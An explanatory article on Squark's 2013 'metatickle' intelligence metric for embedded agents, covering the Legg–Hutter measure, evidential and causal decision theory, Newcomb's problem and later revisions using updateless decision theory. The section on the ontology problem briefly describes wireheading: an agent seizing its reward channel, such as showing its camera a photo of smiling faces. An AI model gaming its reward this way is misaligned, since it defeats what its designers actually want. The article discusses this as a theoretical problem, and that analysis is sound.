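# Squark's metatickle intelligence metric and its use for inferring friendly utility functions

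## Measuring the intelligence of an agent that is part of its world

An intelligence metric is a formula that gives each agent or program a number for how well it achieves goals across possible worlds. On 19 April 2013, Squark, a user of the discussion site LessWrong, proposed a new one in a post titled "Metatickle Intelligence Metrics and Friendly Utility Functions". The metric applies to a program that runs on hardware inside the physical world, and it assumes that some process selecting for intelligence, such as a programmer or evolution, produced that program. Squark also proposes using the metric to infer an agent's goals. If selection for intelligence shapes agents differently depending on their goals, then a known agent's make-up is evidence about its goals, and one could use that evidence to infer what a particular person values. The result would be a utility function, a rule giving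 each possible history of the universe a number for how good it is, and "friendly" here means that the rule fits that person. The post is a short sketch that proves no theorems and takes most of its machinery from Squark's earlier post, *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

Squark starts from the measure that Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed for arbitrary machines. An agent and an environment take turns: the environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. The agent, π, can be any rule that turns the history so far into a next action. The environment, μ, is a computable rule that turns the history into probabilities for the next observation and reward. In one of their examples somebody tosses two coins and the player guesses the number of heads, keeping the coins after a correct guess. With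 fair coins the best agent always guesses one head and wins half the time. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so the total reward that π can expect in μ, written V(π, μ), lies between 0 and 1. The intelligence of π is then

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all these environments. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to some fixed "reference machine". Each extra bit halves the weight. An environment with a ten-bit program counts for 1/1,024 of its value, and one that needs twenty bits counts for about a millionth.

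These weights form the Solomonoff distribution, a mathematical version of Occam's razor that gives more probability to possible worlds that short programs can compute. Nearly everybody continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although Legg and Hutter give a fourth-degree polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) justifies the preference for short explanations by pointing out that there are 2^N possible explanations that are N bits long, so any particular explanation must get less probability as the length grows.

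The formula gives higher scores to agents that do well in many environments. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward scores much higher.

AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter had defined some years before, has the highest Υ score. It starts with the Solomonoff weights as its beliefs about which environment it faces and updates them as it makes observations. At each turn it considers every possible continuation and takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. This maximizes Υ, which is expected reward under the same weights. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this is circular, since they derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's equations. No computer can run AIXI, because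 no program computes K.

The ranking of agents depends on the choice of "some fixed reference machine", which the formula leaves open. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that AIXI scores highest when it uses the same machine as the measure, and that with the right choice of machine, any agent's score can be brought arbitrarily close to its value in any single environment.

### What goes wrong when the agent is a physical thing

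Squark's earlier post lists five complaints about this measure, including that it sets no limit on the agent's computing power. Two of the five concern an agent that is itself physical.

Squark calls one of these problems the duality problem, or anvil problem. In the formula, the agent π is a function separate from the environment μ. The environment affects the agent only through observations, so nothing that happens there can alter the agent, slow it down or destroy it. An AI built to this specification would be certain from the start that nothing could tamper with its mind, and would see no special danger in an anvil falling on its head. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is simulating the player.

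Soares gives an example of what this leaves out. A box holds ten prizes. An agent may take one prize by the ordinary route, or it may crack the box open and take all ten, which requires a very large amount of computation. The box also contains a thermometer, and if the agent gives off too much heat, the box destroys everything inside. Whether an agent should try for all ten depends on how hot its processor runs while it computes. The Legg–Hutter score cannot represent this game because it depends only on the agent's inputs and outputs. AIXI's hypotheses have a related gap. AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below, and AIXI itself does not meet that condition. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a world containing a second AIXI is therefore missing from the first one's hypotheses.

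The other complaint is the ontology problem. Legg and Hutter's agent collects reward through an input channel. Replacing the reward with another function of the agent's actions and observations still leaves the utility dependent on what passes through the channel, not on the state of the world. Squark expects such an agent to "wirehead", that is, to seize the channel and feed itself good inputs. In Soares's illustration, an agent rewarded when its camera shows smiling faces can earn the reward by propping a photograph of smiling faces in front of the lens. If the designer wants diamonds, the natural goal is a count of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Scoring an agent on that goal requires finding the atoms inside a model of the world that may describe physics in quite different terms.

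### Putting the agent inside

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, took down the wall between agent and environment in two steps. First they let the environment hold the agent's code and memory. At each turn the agent proposes a next version of itself, and the environment determines which version actually runs. Then they let the environment do the agent's computing as well, so that no outside processor remains. What is left is a stretch of the world's own state, and its value is

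V(h) = Σ_π ρ(π | h) · [γ · u(hπ) + V(hπ)]

Here h is everything the agent's part of the world has contained so far, π is what it contains next, ρ is the probability that the world produces π after h, u is the utility, and γ is a discount for the time step. A designer chooses only the initial program, up to some maximum length, and the best agent is the one with the highest value.

They give the example of a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent is a patch of cells containing a pattern that serves as its "heart", and it scores 1 for every step the heart survives. Moving patterns drift in from outside and can destroy the heart, so a good initial patch learns to dodge them. This agent can die, which deals with the anvil problem, and its utility function can depend on the whole grid, which eases the ontology problem.

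The ranking of agents now depends on ρ, because a world that can read an agent's code can treat agents differently. Orseau and Ring point out that for every agent, there is an environment that gives that agent no reward and gives all others full reward. No agent is therefore best in every environment, and agents can't be ranked until ρ is specified. Orseau and Ring recommend a universal distribution like Solomonoff's, biased with whatever we know about our world, but concede that "we greatly lack insight" into it. Squark found the framework too general without constraints on ρ. Soares objected that it presupposes a description of our beliefs about the environment, which a theory of learning from inside the world should supply. Wyeth and Hutter similarly doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

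In Orseau and Ring's model, the only genuine choice belongs to whatever wrote the initial program, for instance a programmer, who is part of the environment too. They therefore also raise the question of which process generated the bits that implement an intelligent agent, or which environments would most probably have done so, but they do not seek to answer it. The question makes no sense in the older framework, where the agent simply exists from the first step. Squark's metric depends on an assumption about the answer to this question.

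### The quasi-Solomonoff distribution

Squark first has to choose a distribution for ρ. The plain Solomonoff distribution is unsuitable for an agent inside the world because it includes worlds in which the agent's hardware does not work as hardware. A programmer writing an AI for a computer M must know the rules by which M operates to write sensible code. Squark calls this knowledge the tentative model D. Squark therefore uses the quasi-Solomonoff distribution, which is the Solomonoff distribution updated on a period t in which the world behaved according to D. The length of the period represents how sure the programmer is of D. The agent is the program Q that one reads off the state of the world at time t, the end of the period.

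The weakest form of D only rules out some changes of state. For example, it may rule out any step in which M violates its own instruction set but leave the value of M's input register unrestricted. The update then discards every world that breaks a rule before time t. D can also give full probabilities for each next state, in which case D governs the world up to t and the Solomonoff distribution governs it afterwards. An intermediate form describes the dynamics but leaves the starting conditions open. The richer forms help with the ontology problem because the utility function can refer to anything D describes, such as atoms or cells in a grid.

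Suppose a ten-bit program computes a world in which M obeys its rules for one step and then malfunctions, and a fifteen-bit program computes a world in which M always obeys them. The Solomonoff distribution favours the malfunctioning world by 32 to 1, but updating on t steps of correct behaviour eliminates that world if t is at least 2. Squark's February 2014 follow-up, *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, makes the penalty gradual. It gives each hypothesis H the weight 2^(−L(H)) · (1 − e^(−t(H)/t)), where L(H) is its length in bits and t(H) is the time for which it agrees with the model. The malfunctioning world is still favoured by about 3 to 1 when t = 10, but the working world is favoured by about the same ratio when t = 100.

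Another LessWrong post, *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, similarly suggests replacing the Solomonoff distribution with the result of updating it on data from our universe. Squark's period of observation, however, is imaginary and serves to express trust in D. Replying to a reader of the earlier post, Squark claimed a further benefit, that the choice of reference machine matters less and less among the long programs that survive the update. This seems only partly right. A program's lengths on two reference machines differ by at most a fixed number of bits, and enough data will outweigh a fixed difference. But updating on D gives information only about what D covers. If D leaves the inputs of M open, two reference machines can still give different probabilities for those inputs, however large t is.

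### Two candidate metrics

Given a distribution, Squark treats the program Q as a decision made by a programmer who must enter some code into a robot or, more loosely, by evolution selecting a genome. How good the decision is depends on the decision theory used to judge it. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news, judged by probabilities conditional on the act. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act that would cause the best results and ignores what the act is merely evidence for.

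The standard case in which EDT and causal decision theory disagree is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor, Ω, has set out two boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if Ω predicted that you would take only that box, and is empty if Ω predicted that you would take both. If Ω is right 99% of the time, your expected payoff is $990,000 if you take only the second box and $11,000 if you take both, so EDT recommends taking only the second. A causal decision theorist replies that the $1,000,000 is already either in the box or not, so taking both gets you $1,000 more in either case.

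Squark's first metric follows EDT:

I_EDT(Q) = E[U | the program at time t is Q]

This is the expected utility, under the quasi-Solomonoff distribution, of the universes in which Q exists. But Q may exist mostly in universes that have high utility for reasons other than what Q does. Squark's example is a universe with pink unicorns, which are very fond of a certain Q and tend to create it. If pink unicorns are worth a lot of utility, Q gets a high score without doing anything intelligent.

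Suppose, for example, that 1% of the probability goes to universes with unicorns, and that Q appears in half of those and in one in a thousand of the rest. A universe with unicorns has utility 0.9 whatever the program does, and without unicorns Q achieves 0.1. A more capable program, Q′, achieves 0.5 without unicorns and appears in one in a thousand universes of either kind. Learning that Q exists raises the probability of unicorns from 1% to 83%, so I_EDT(Q) is about 0.77. I_EDT(Q′) is only about 0.50, so the metric ranks the less capable program higher.

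Wyeth and Hutter found a related effect when they changed AIXI so that one universal distribution covers both the agent's actions and its observations. Hypotheses that made the agent's actions likely gained weight when it took those actions, and the modified agent's beliefs encoded a form of EDT. This seems to be a general hazard when hypotheses about the world also have to explain the agent's actions.

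The second metric follows CDT:

I_CDT(Q) = E[U, if something outside physics set the program to Q at time t]

Squark describes a "divine intervention" in which every universe keeps its original probability and Q appears in each at time t, whatever that universe's laws would have produced. Q no longer gains anything from the unicorns. In the example, I_CDT(Q) falls to about 0.11 and I_CDT(Q′) stays at 0.50, so Q′ ranks above Q, as it should.

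But no universe under consideration contains such an intervention, and because I_CDT assumes one, an agent that scores well on it must act as if its own existence were no evidence about anything. If Q finds itself running, it has good reason to put the chance of unicorns at 83%, but it scores higher on I_CDT by planning as if the chance were 1%. The assumption also gives bad results in Newcomb's problem. Suppose Ω predicts what the agent will do and fills the boxes before time t. Inserting a program at t doesn't change the contents, so a program that takes both boxes always outscores one that takes a single box, even if it knows about the prediction.

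Squark's earlier post tried to avoid this problem with updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the policy that looks best before any observation. This gave a criterion for maximal intelligence but no score for comparing programs. The metatickle post returns to the conditional expectation in I_EDT and changes the probability distribution used to compute it, on the grounds that a programmer who finds Q in the machine knows that no unicorn put it there.

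## Defining intelligence by assuming the agent was selected for it

Squark's change to the probability distribution is named after a defence of EDT that the philosophers Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey developed in the early 1980s. They faced a problem of the same form. EDT counts what an act is evidence of, even when the act does nothing to cause it.

### The metatickle defence

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, explains the defence with a case in which a gene causes both lung cancer and an enjoyment of cigarettes, while smoking itself is harmless. Under CDT, someone who enjoys cigarettes should smoke. EDT seems to imply that they should abstain, because smoking is a sign of having the gene. Eells replied that the gene can influence a rational person's choice only through that person's beliefs and desires, so people who know their own beliefs and desires already have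 any evidence about the gene that their choice would give them.

Suppose, for illustration, that half the population carries the gene, and that 80% of carriers but only 20% of non-carriers crave cigarettes. Suppose also that 90% of people with the craving smoke, as do 10% of people without it. A random smoker then has a 74% chance of carrying the gene, and a random abstainer has a 26% chance. Among people with the craving, however, the chance is 80% whether or not they smoke. Once you have noticed your craving, smoking gives you no further evidence about whether you carry the gene, so EDT and CDT both recommend smoking.

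A "tickle" is any sensation that reveals the hidden cause. A metatickle is a proposition about the agent's own beliefs and desires, and Eells thought that a sophisticated agent always has one available. Jeffrey reached a similar conclusion without mentioning common causes. He argued that agents act on the beliefs they hold when deliberation ends, and by then they can predict their act so well that performing it gives them almost no new information.

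Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, regards an objection by Brian Skyrms as more fundamental than the others. Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process in which the agent's probability of choosing an act rises while that act has the higher expected value, and the act provides weaker evidence as the agent becomes certain of either choice. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box has the higher expected value as long as it raises the probability of the $1,000,000 by more than a tenth of a percentage point. For an undecided agent the increase is much larger, so the agent leans towards taking one box. The increase shrinks as the agent becomes more certain, and when it reaches a tenth of a point, the two acts have equal expected value and the agent's probabilities stop changing. The agent is then almost sure of taking one box but still sees a link between the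 act and the money, so deliberation doesn't produce the promised agreement with CDT.

Skyrms had tied the fading of the evidential link to certainty about the act, but Huttegger lets the link fade independently. Huttegger argues that agents have no reason to stop deliberating when two acts look equally good, since they can still learn about their own attitudes. If they do, the evidential gap between the acts shrinks below a tenth of a point, taking both boxes becomes the better act, and deliberation reverses direction. In this model, deliberation leads to taking both boxes from every starting point. Huttegger acknowledges that your act is still evidence if you believe the predictor knows something about how you decide that you could not discover by reflection. David Lewis had similarly complained that decision theory should also guide people who can't quite tell how strong their own desires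 are. Huttegger answers that any theory of rational choice idealizes, and that the fair comparison is between the best versions of EDT and CDT.

Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, grants Eells that deliberation removes the misleading link but argues that the defence still fails. In Sobel's example, a cinema-goer wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. The cinema flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen, too briefly for anyone to notice consciously, when and only when there is popcorn. The cinema-goer is suggestible and would probably go to the lobby only under the influence of this signal, so going would be a nearly certain sign of popcorn, and EDT recommends it. As the cinema-goer becomes surer of going, popcorn seems more likely. By the end, going provides no further evidence of popcorn, but only because the cinema-goer is already convinced that there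 is some, and it would have been sensible to stay seated. Removing the link is enough in Newcomb's problem, since both boxes together always hold $1,000 more than one, but in Sobel's example the agent can still have a bad belief after the link is gone.

### From an act to a program

A LessWrong reader who had found only paywalled papers asked what "metatickle" meant. Squark replied that the same paywall had made it impossible to check the term's connection to the new metric. Squark had taken the term from a brief second-hand discussion in Eliezer Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory, and the idea described there seemed to Squark very close to the metric. Another reader then pointed to the papers by Eells and Sobel.

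The analogy holds up fairly well. The program found in the machine corresponds to the act, and the pink unicorns correspond to the gene. Like Eells, Squark keeps the conditional expectation and tries to add the missing knowledge, which here is that a programmer made the program.

One could write the programmer into the tentative model D, but Squark thinks this is impractical. *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* adds that a simpler model leaves room for a "purist" notion of intelligence that doesn't depend on the details of whoever built the agent. Squark therefore assumes a generic optimization process O, described only by its optimization power β, which measures how strongly O favours intelligent programs.

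The analogy is looser in what the added knowledge achieves and who has it. Given the craving, smoking carries no information about the gene. Assuming O only raises the probability of universes where intelligent programs tend to arise, and a program can still be evidence for unicorns. Eells's agent relies on introspection, whereas in Squark's story the programmer knows where the program came from, and the program need not know anything about itself.

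### The definition

In *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, a universe's physics is a program R that computes the probability of each next state. R may therefore leave it to chance which agent program Q is in the machine at time t. Let P(R) be the probability of R under the quasi-Solomonoff distribution, and let E_R be an average over what may happen in a universe with physics R. Squark multiplies P(R) by a factor that depends on β and on the intelligence of the programs that R produces. A formula that fits Squark's description, though it is a reconstruction, is

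P′(R) = P(R) · E_R[exp(β · I(Q))] / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The intelligence of a program is then its conditional expected utility under the new distribution:

I(Q) = E′[U | the program at time t is Q]

With β = 0, every factor is 1, so I equals I_EDT, the first of Squark's two earlier metrics. With β = 10, a physics that always produces a program of intelligence 0.6 gets a factor of about 403, and one that always produces a program of intelligence 0.1 gets a factor of about 2.7.

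The definition is circular, as Squark points out, because computing I requires the new probabilities, which themselves depend on I. The two lines are therefore an equation that I has to satisfy, much as the agent in Eells's account looks for a state of mind that further reflection would not change.

Squark suggested that a fixed-point theorem might show that a solution exists, or that there is only one, but had not tried to prove either. If utilities in the formula above lie between 0 and 1, its right-hand side continuously maps any list of scores between 0 and 1 to another such list. If there are also finitely many programs, each with some chance of occurring, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some list is left unchanged and is therefore a solution. Tychonoff's version of the theorem covers an infinite list. The solution is also unique when selection is weak enough that β is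 below 2, because changing each score by at most δ changes the right-hand side by at most βδ/2.

### A calculation with two universes

Squark gives no numerical example, so this invented one has two possible universes and two programs. In the workshop universe, which has probability 0.8, somebody is trying to build an intelligent program. With probability 0.9 they produce a smart program, which achieves a utility of 0.6. Otherwise they produce a dull one, which achieves 0.1. In the unicorn universe, which has probability 0.2, unicorns always install the dull program, and utility is 1 whatever the program does.

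I_EDT gives the smart program 0.60, because it exists only in the workshop. The dull program gets

(0.8 · 0.1 · 0.1 + 0.2 · 1) / (0.8 · 0.1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.74

so I_EDT prefers it. I_CDT, which imagines an outside intervention that installs the program in either universe, gives 0.68 to the smart program and 0.28 to the dull one.

Now set β to 10. The smart program still scores 0.60, since no reweighting can give it another home. Call the dull program's score x. The workshop's factor is w = 0.9e⁶ + 0.1e^(10x), the unicorn universe's is v = e^(10x), and x must satisfy

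x = (0.008w + 0.2v) / (0.08w + 0.2v)

Three values of x do so.

| | Smart program | Dull program | Chance of unicorns, given the dull program |
|---|---|---|---|
| I_EDT | 0.60 | 0.74 | 71% |
| I_CDT | 0.68 | 0.28 | 20% |
| β = 10, low solution | 0.60 | 0.12 | 2% |
| β = 10, middle solution | 0.60 | 0.46 | 40% |
| β = 10, high solution | 0.60 | 0.96 | 95% |

Squark wanted the low solution, which treats the dull program as a mistake made in the workshop and gives it a score little higher than the 0.1 it achieves there. In the high solution, the dull program counts as brilliant. Selecting for "intelligence" in this sense favours universes that produce dull programs, which are mostly unicorn universes, and the unicorns' utility then justifies the high score. The cinema-goer in Sobel's popcorn problem makes much the same mistake by treating an inclination as evidence and then acting on the belief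 it produced.

Squark offers no rule for choosing among solutions. A natural way to find a solution is to guess x, put the guess into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. Starting from the I_EDT score of 0.74, this gives 0.90, then 0.95, and settles at 0.96. Starting from the I_CDT score of 0.28, it gives 0.19, then 0.14, and settles at 0.12. The process reaches the high solution from any guess above the middle one and the low solution from any guess below it.

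Khan applied Huttegger's model to a problem called Death in Damascus and found that the starting point can matter in a similar way. Death, a reliable predictor, will be waiting tomorrow wherever he expects a traveller to be. The traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Survival adds 10 to the traveller's utility and fleeing subtracts 1. The traveller has two conditional probabilities for Death being in Aleppo, one given staying and one given fleeing, and Khan supposes that they approach each other by the shortest path. If their initial sum is less than 0.9, the traveller ends up certain to flee, and if it is more, certain to stay. The metatickle removes the misleading evidence in both cases but doesn't determine the act.

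Weaker selection does not help in the two-universe example. Below a β of about 7.5, the equation has only the bad solution. The dull program's score rises from 0.74 at β = 0 to about 0.90 at β = 5, so a moderate amount of optimization power makes the error of I_EDT worse. This happens because O selects for whatever the metric rewards, and at small β the metric is still close to I_EDT, which rewards the dull program.

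None of this depends much on the reconstruction. Squark's description would also fit a factor of exp(β · E_R[I(Q)]), which averages the intelligence before taking the exponential. With β = 10, that version also has three solutions, at about 0.13, 0.45 and 0.99.

### Why the physics has to leave something to chance

The low solution exists only because the workshop sometimes fails. If the workshop always produced the smart program, the dull program would exist only among unicorns. No workshop could then have produced it by mistake, so it would score 1 whatever the value of β, even though a perfect score for a dull program seems perverse.

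The same thing happens whenever each physics determines its program with certainty. All the universes that contain Q then have the same factor, exp(β · I(Q)), which cancels from the numerator and denominator of the conditional expectation, so I equals I_EDT. The reweighting changes a program's score only through the other programs that the same physics might have produced. The workshop, for example, might also have produced clever programs, so the reweighting makes it a more probable origin for a dull one.

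This makes the metric sensitive to a seemingly notational choice about how to describe universes. One could describe the fallible workshop as two universes, one with probability 0.72 that always yields the smart program and one with probability 0.08 that always yields the dull one. Every history keeps its probability, and I_EDT stays at 0.74. But each physics now determines its program, so the metatickle score is also 0.74 for every β, and the low solution disappears. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* describes a universe as a pair, R and a string of random numbers that settle the chance events. If one reweighted the pairs instead of R alone, the metric would always equal I_EDT. Squark's definition therefore needs a principled way to distinguish the laws of a universe from its chance events, and the post doesn't provide one.

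### Letting the optimization power grow

Squark proposes letting β go to infinity, which corresponds to a perfect optimization process, and suspects that the metric converges in many cases. In the two-universe example, the dull program's score converges to a different limit along each of three solutions: 0.10 along the low one, 0.60 along the middle one and about 0.97 along the high one. If you start at β = 0, where the solution is unique, and follow it continuously as β rises, you reach the limit of about 0.97.

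Squark also expects the unicorn effect to disappear in this limit, but only for highly intelligent programs. Explaining the origin of such a program without anything like an optimization process would require a very complex hypothesis, which would get little Solomonoff weight. Suppose a capable program is 1,000 bits long. A physics with unicorns that happen to love exactly this program has to spell the program out, which takes about 1,000 bits. A physics containing a general search for intelligent programs might take 300 bits to describe, plus 200 bits to single out this program among 2²⁰⁰ equally good ones, for a total of 500. The search is then 2⁵⁰⁰ times more likely to be the program's origin.

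This argument is plausible, and the dull program is no counterexample to it, since a dull program may be so short that specifying unicorns who want it adds little complexity. But the argument relies on the Solomonoff weights, which I_EDT has too. Increasing β adds little for the best programs, because no physics can receive a larger factor than one that always produces the highest-scoring program, whether through engineers or unicorns. If the unicorns in the example always installed the smart program instead of the dull one, the smart program would score 0.69 both at β = 0 and in the limit of large β, although it achieves only 0.6 in the workshop. Only a lower prior probability for the unicorns would reduce this score.

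Unicorns could also prefer intelligent programs in general. This preference might have a short description, and it would amount to an optimization process, so neither the Solomonoff weights nor a large β would penalize it. Intelligent programs would then still get some credit for the unicorns' utility. If the unicorns did not favor some of these programs over others, the credit would be spread over all of them and might not change their ranking much.

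Squark extends the definition to several agents, each with its own utility function, program and optimization power. The single equation becomes a system of equations, because each agent's score depends on a distribution that in turn depends on the intelligence of all the agents. The scores define a game, and Squark suggests studying its Nash equilibria, the combinations of programs in which no agent could raise its score by changing only its own program. The limit of perfect optimization is ambiguous in this game, because the result can depend on how fast the different values of β grow relative to one another.

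## What the metric says about Newcomb's problem, and why Squark replaced it

In Newcomb's problem, the metric favours different programs depending on when Ω makes its prediction. If Ω examines the finished program after time t, the metric favours programs that take one box. If Ω fills the boxes before t, by modelling the optimization process O that will produce the program, Squark says the metric favours programs that take both boxes.

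### Predicting the program or predicting its maker

Suppose the first box always holds a utility of 0.1, and the second holds 0.9 if Ω predicts one-boxing and 0 otherwise. If Ω reads the program after t, a one-boxer gets 0.9 and a two-boxer gets 0.1 in every universe. Reweighting the universes changes nothing, so these are also the metatickle scores for every β. I_CDT gives the same scores, because its hypothetical intervention happens before Ω reads the program.

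When Ω acts before t, there is no program to read, so Ω works out what O is likely to produce. O favours programs that score highly on the metric. If two-boxers score higher, Ω expects a two-boxer and leaves the second box empty. A two-boxer then gets 0.1 and a one-boxer gets nothing, which confirms the assumption that two-boxers score higher. Squark acknowledges that the reasoning is self-referential but considers the result sensible.

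In defence, Squark first argues that a one-boxer could come out of such a process only as a statistical fluke, which Ω could not have foreseen, so the second box would be empty anyway. Squark also argues that O's purpose is to maximize intelligence, not utility, and compares O to the philosophy students in Yudkowsky's writings who would rather win an argument than win money. Squark sees nothing paradoxical in more intelligence going with less utility if Ω pays out only when O makes the program unintelligent.

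Defenders of CDT likewise say that Ω rewards irrational people. The usual answer is that Ω cares only about which boxes you take, however you reach the decision, so nothing stops you from taking one box and getting rich. Squark replies that this answer doesn't apply here, because from O's point of view the program is the final decision. This is hard to follow, because if the program is O's final decision, then Ω is responding to a prediction of that decision, and the usual answer seems to apply.

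The argument about flukes also assumes that O is known to favour two-boxers. Within any single universe, the two-boxer scores 0.1 more, because the second box holds the same amount for both programs. But the metric averages over universes, and finding a one-boxer in the machine may be evidence about which universe this is. For example, there might be two equally probable universes. In one, O produces a one-boxer 90% of the time, so Ω fills the second box. In the other, O produces a two-boxer 90% of the time, so Ω leaves it empty. With β = 0, the one-boxer then scores 0.81 and the two-boxer 0.19.

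Under the formula reconstructed earlier, the one-boxer scores higher than the two-boxer for every β. Each universe sometimes produces each program, so the reweighting can favour one universe over the other by at most 9 to 1, and even then the one-boxer would score 0.45 and the two-boxer 0.11. The alternative formula, which averages intelligence before taking the exponential, has a solution that matches Squark's verdict when β is 100. In that solution the one-boxer scores about 0.004 and the two-boxer 0.10. In another solution, the one-boxer scores 0.90 and the two-boxer 0.85. Two-boxing therefore follows if O's leanings are given, but not from the definition alone.

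Even where Squark's verdict holds, a programmer who wants utility has reason to ignore it. If Ω knows that a programmer writes one-boxers 90% of the time, that programmer can expect a utility of 0.91, while one known to write two-boxers 90% of the time can expect 0.09. Squark answers that O is not trying to maximize utility. That is consistent, but it means the most "intelligent" program may be one that nobody with the goal U would want to build. The answer also fits badly with Squark's own account in *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, where an intelligence metric measures the value of a decision about what to program into one's robot.

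### Why Squark did not settle for I_CDT

I_CDT gives Squark's preferred answer in both versions of the problem and needs no self-referential equation. Squark still rejects it, because a program that scores well on I_CDT cannot infer anything about the world from its own make-up.

A robot finds heat sensors in its own design and must immediately prepare for either a desert or a sea. Deserts and seas are equally probable, but selection produces robots with heat sensors nine times as often in deserts as in seas. If the two kinds of universe are otherwise mirror images, their reweighting factors cancel, and the metatickle metric scores preparing for the desert at 0.9 and preparing for the sea at 0.1. I_CDT, which ignores how the sensors came to be there, gives both 0.5. The metatickle metric's advantage here comes from the same kind of inference that made a one-boxer evidence for a full box.

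### Several agents

Ω is an agent too, and Squark's extension to several agents could represent it as one. The natural extension of the reconstructed formula for two agents is

P′(R) = P(R) · E_R[exp(β₁I₁ + β₂I₂)] / Z

where each agent's score I is the expected value of its own utility, given both programs.

The limit of perfect optimization depends on how fast each β grows, as an invented example shows. In universe X, the usual pair of programs scores 0.8 for the first agent and 0.2 for the second. In universe Y, a different pair scores 0.3 and 0.6. If both agents have the same β, the factors are about e^(1.0β) for X and e^(0.9β) for Y, so X dominates as β grows. If the second agent's β is always twice the first's, the factors are about e^(1.2β₁) and e^(1.5β₁), so Y dominates. Suppose both universes occasionally produce a third pair by accident, equally often, and this pair scores 0.5 for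 the first agent in X and 0.1 in Y. The first agent's score for it then tends to 0.5 when the two βs are equal and to 0.1 when the second is twice the first.

### The first attempt with updateless decision theory

Before turning to metatickles, Squark tried updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*. Using UDT required a way to determine what would follow if a program were Q, without treating Q as evidence about the universe.

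The attempt used two predictors of utility, each limited to running time T. Both receive a complete specification of the universe, including chance events, and one also receives the information that the program is Q. This extra information doesn't help if T is very large, because the other predictor can work out Q without it, or if T is very small, because neither predictor has time to use its input. The information makes the greatest difference at an intermediate time, which Squark calls T*, when a predictor can't work out Q but can work out what Q would lead to.

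A program counts as maximally intelligent if no other program would look better to such a predictor, averaged over the universes that give rise to Q. Squark did not think it sensible to compare the size of the gain across programs, so the definition did not rank them. Squark also left open whether any program meets the condition.

### Replacing limited time with limited proofs

The February 2014 post calls this use of UDT unsatisfactory. It says only that Squark later tried an approach "related to metatickle EDT", without naming a fault in it. The post then returns to UDT, replacing the time-limited predictor with logical uncertainty, which means assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that one has not yet proved or refuted.

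Squark's method is essentially the one Benja, another LessWrong user, had already proposed. It labels every statement true or false by tossing a fair coin, and tosses all the coins again if the results contain a contradiction that a proof of length D or less can expose. The probability of a statement is the chance that it ends up labelled true. Suppose the only contradiction short enough to detect is between "A", "A implies B" and "not B". This rules out one of the eight ways to label A, B and "A implies B". B is true in four of the remaining seven, so its probability rises from 50% to about 57%. As D grows, every provable statement eventually reaches a probability of 1.

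The new metric applies this to each hypothesis H about the universe:

I(Q) = E_H[ E_L[ U(H) | "H produces Q" ] ]

The outer average uses the quasi-Solomonoff weights. The inner average, E_L, is the expected utility under logical uncertainty, supposing that H produces Q, with D as large as possible before a proof refutes the supposition. One supposes this even of hypotheses that in fact produce some other program. A universe with pink unicorns therefore keeps its original weight whichever program one is grading, and Q gets no credit for being the program that such a universe tends to produce.

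The metric also needs no intervention from outside physics, which matters when Ω predicts the program by modelling its maker. If there is a short proof that Ω's prediction matches whatever H produces, then supposing that H produces a one-boxer implies that the second box is full. In the earlier example, the one-boxer would score 0.9 and the two-boxer 0.1. This reverses the verdict Squark defended ten months earlier, though Squark does not give the reversal as a reason for the change.

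Readers of the post questioned both layers of the formula. One asked how the score depended on Q at all, and Squark explained that the inner average is calculated assuming that H produces Q. Another objected that one cannot condition on "there are no contradictions of length D" because it is not a statement in the formal system. Squark replied that it is a condition on the whole set of coin tosses. A third argued that the probabilities of some unprovable statements would never converge as D grew, because new contradictions like the one above would keep changing them. Squark had no proof either way but answered that a failure to converge does no harm as long as the utility function is computable.

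### An ideal universe and a physical one

In March 2014 Squark published a list of faults in the February metric. It still depended on t, the length of the period in which the world is supposed to follow the tentative model D, and the right value of t was hard to determine. Updating on this period also conflicted with UDT, in which the agent does not update at all. The metric also handled some problems badly if the agent was missing from one of the possible universes. Squark's example is counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor asks you for money if a coin lands tails, and pays you if it lands heads, but only if it predicts that you would have handed over the money after tails.

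The remaining fault concerned whether an agent could trust its own mind. Suppose D describes the agent as a human brain, down to the level of particle physics, and the agent discovers that it is a computer simulation that models nothing smaller than molecules. The world has then violated D from an early time, and the agent loses its grounds for believing that its mind works. Squark compares the agent to a Boltzmann brain, a mind assembled by random fluctuations whose memories can't be trusted.

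Squark's remedy was to separate the universe in which the agent's hardware follows its rules from the universe in which utility counts. In plainer notation than Squark's, the new metric is

I(Q) = E_X[ E_Y[ E_L[ U(Y) | "X produces Q" ] ] | X obeys D ]

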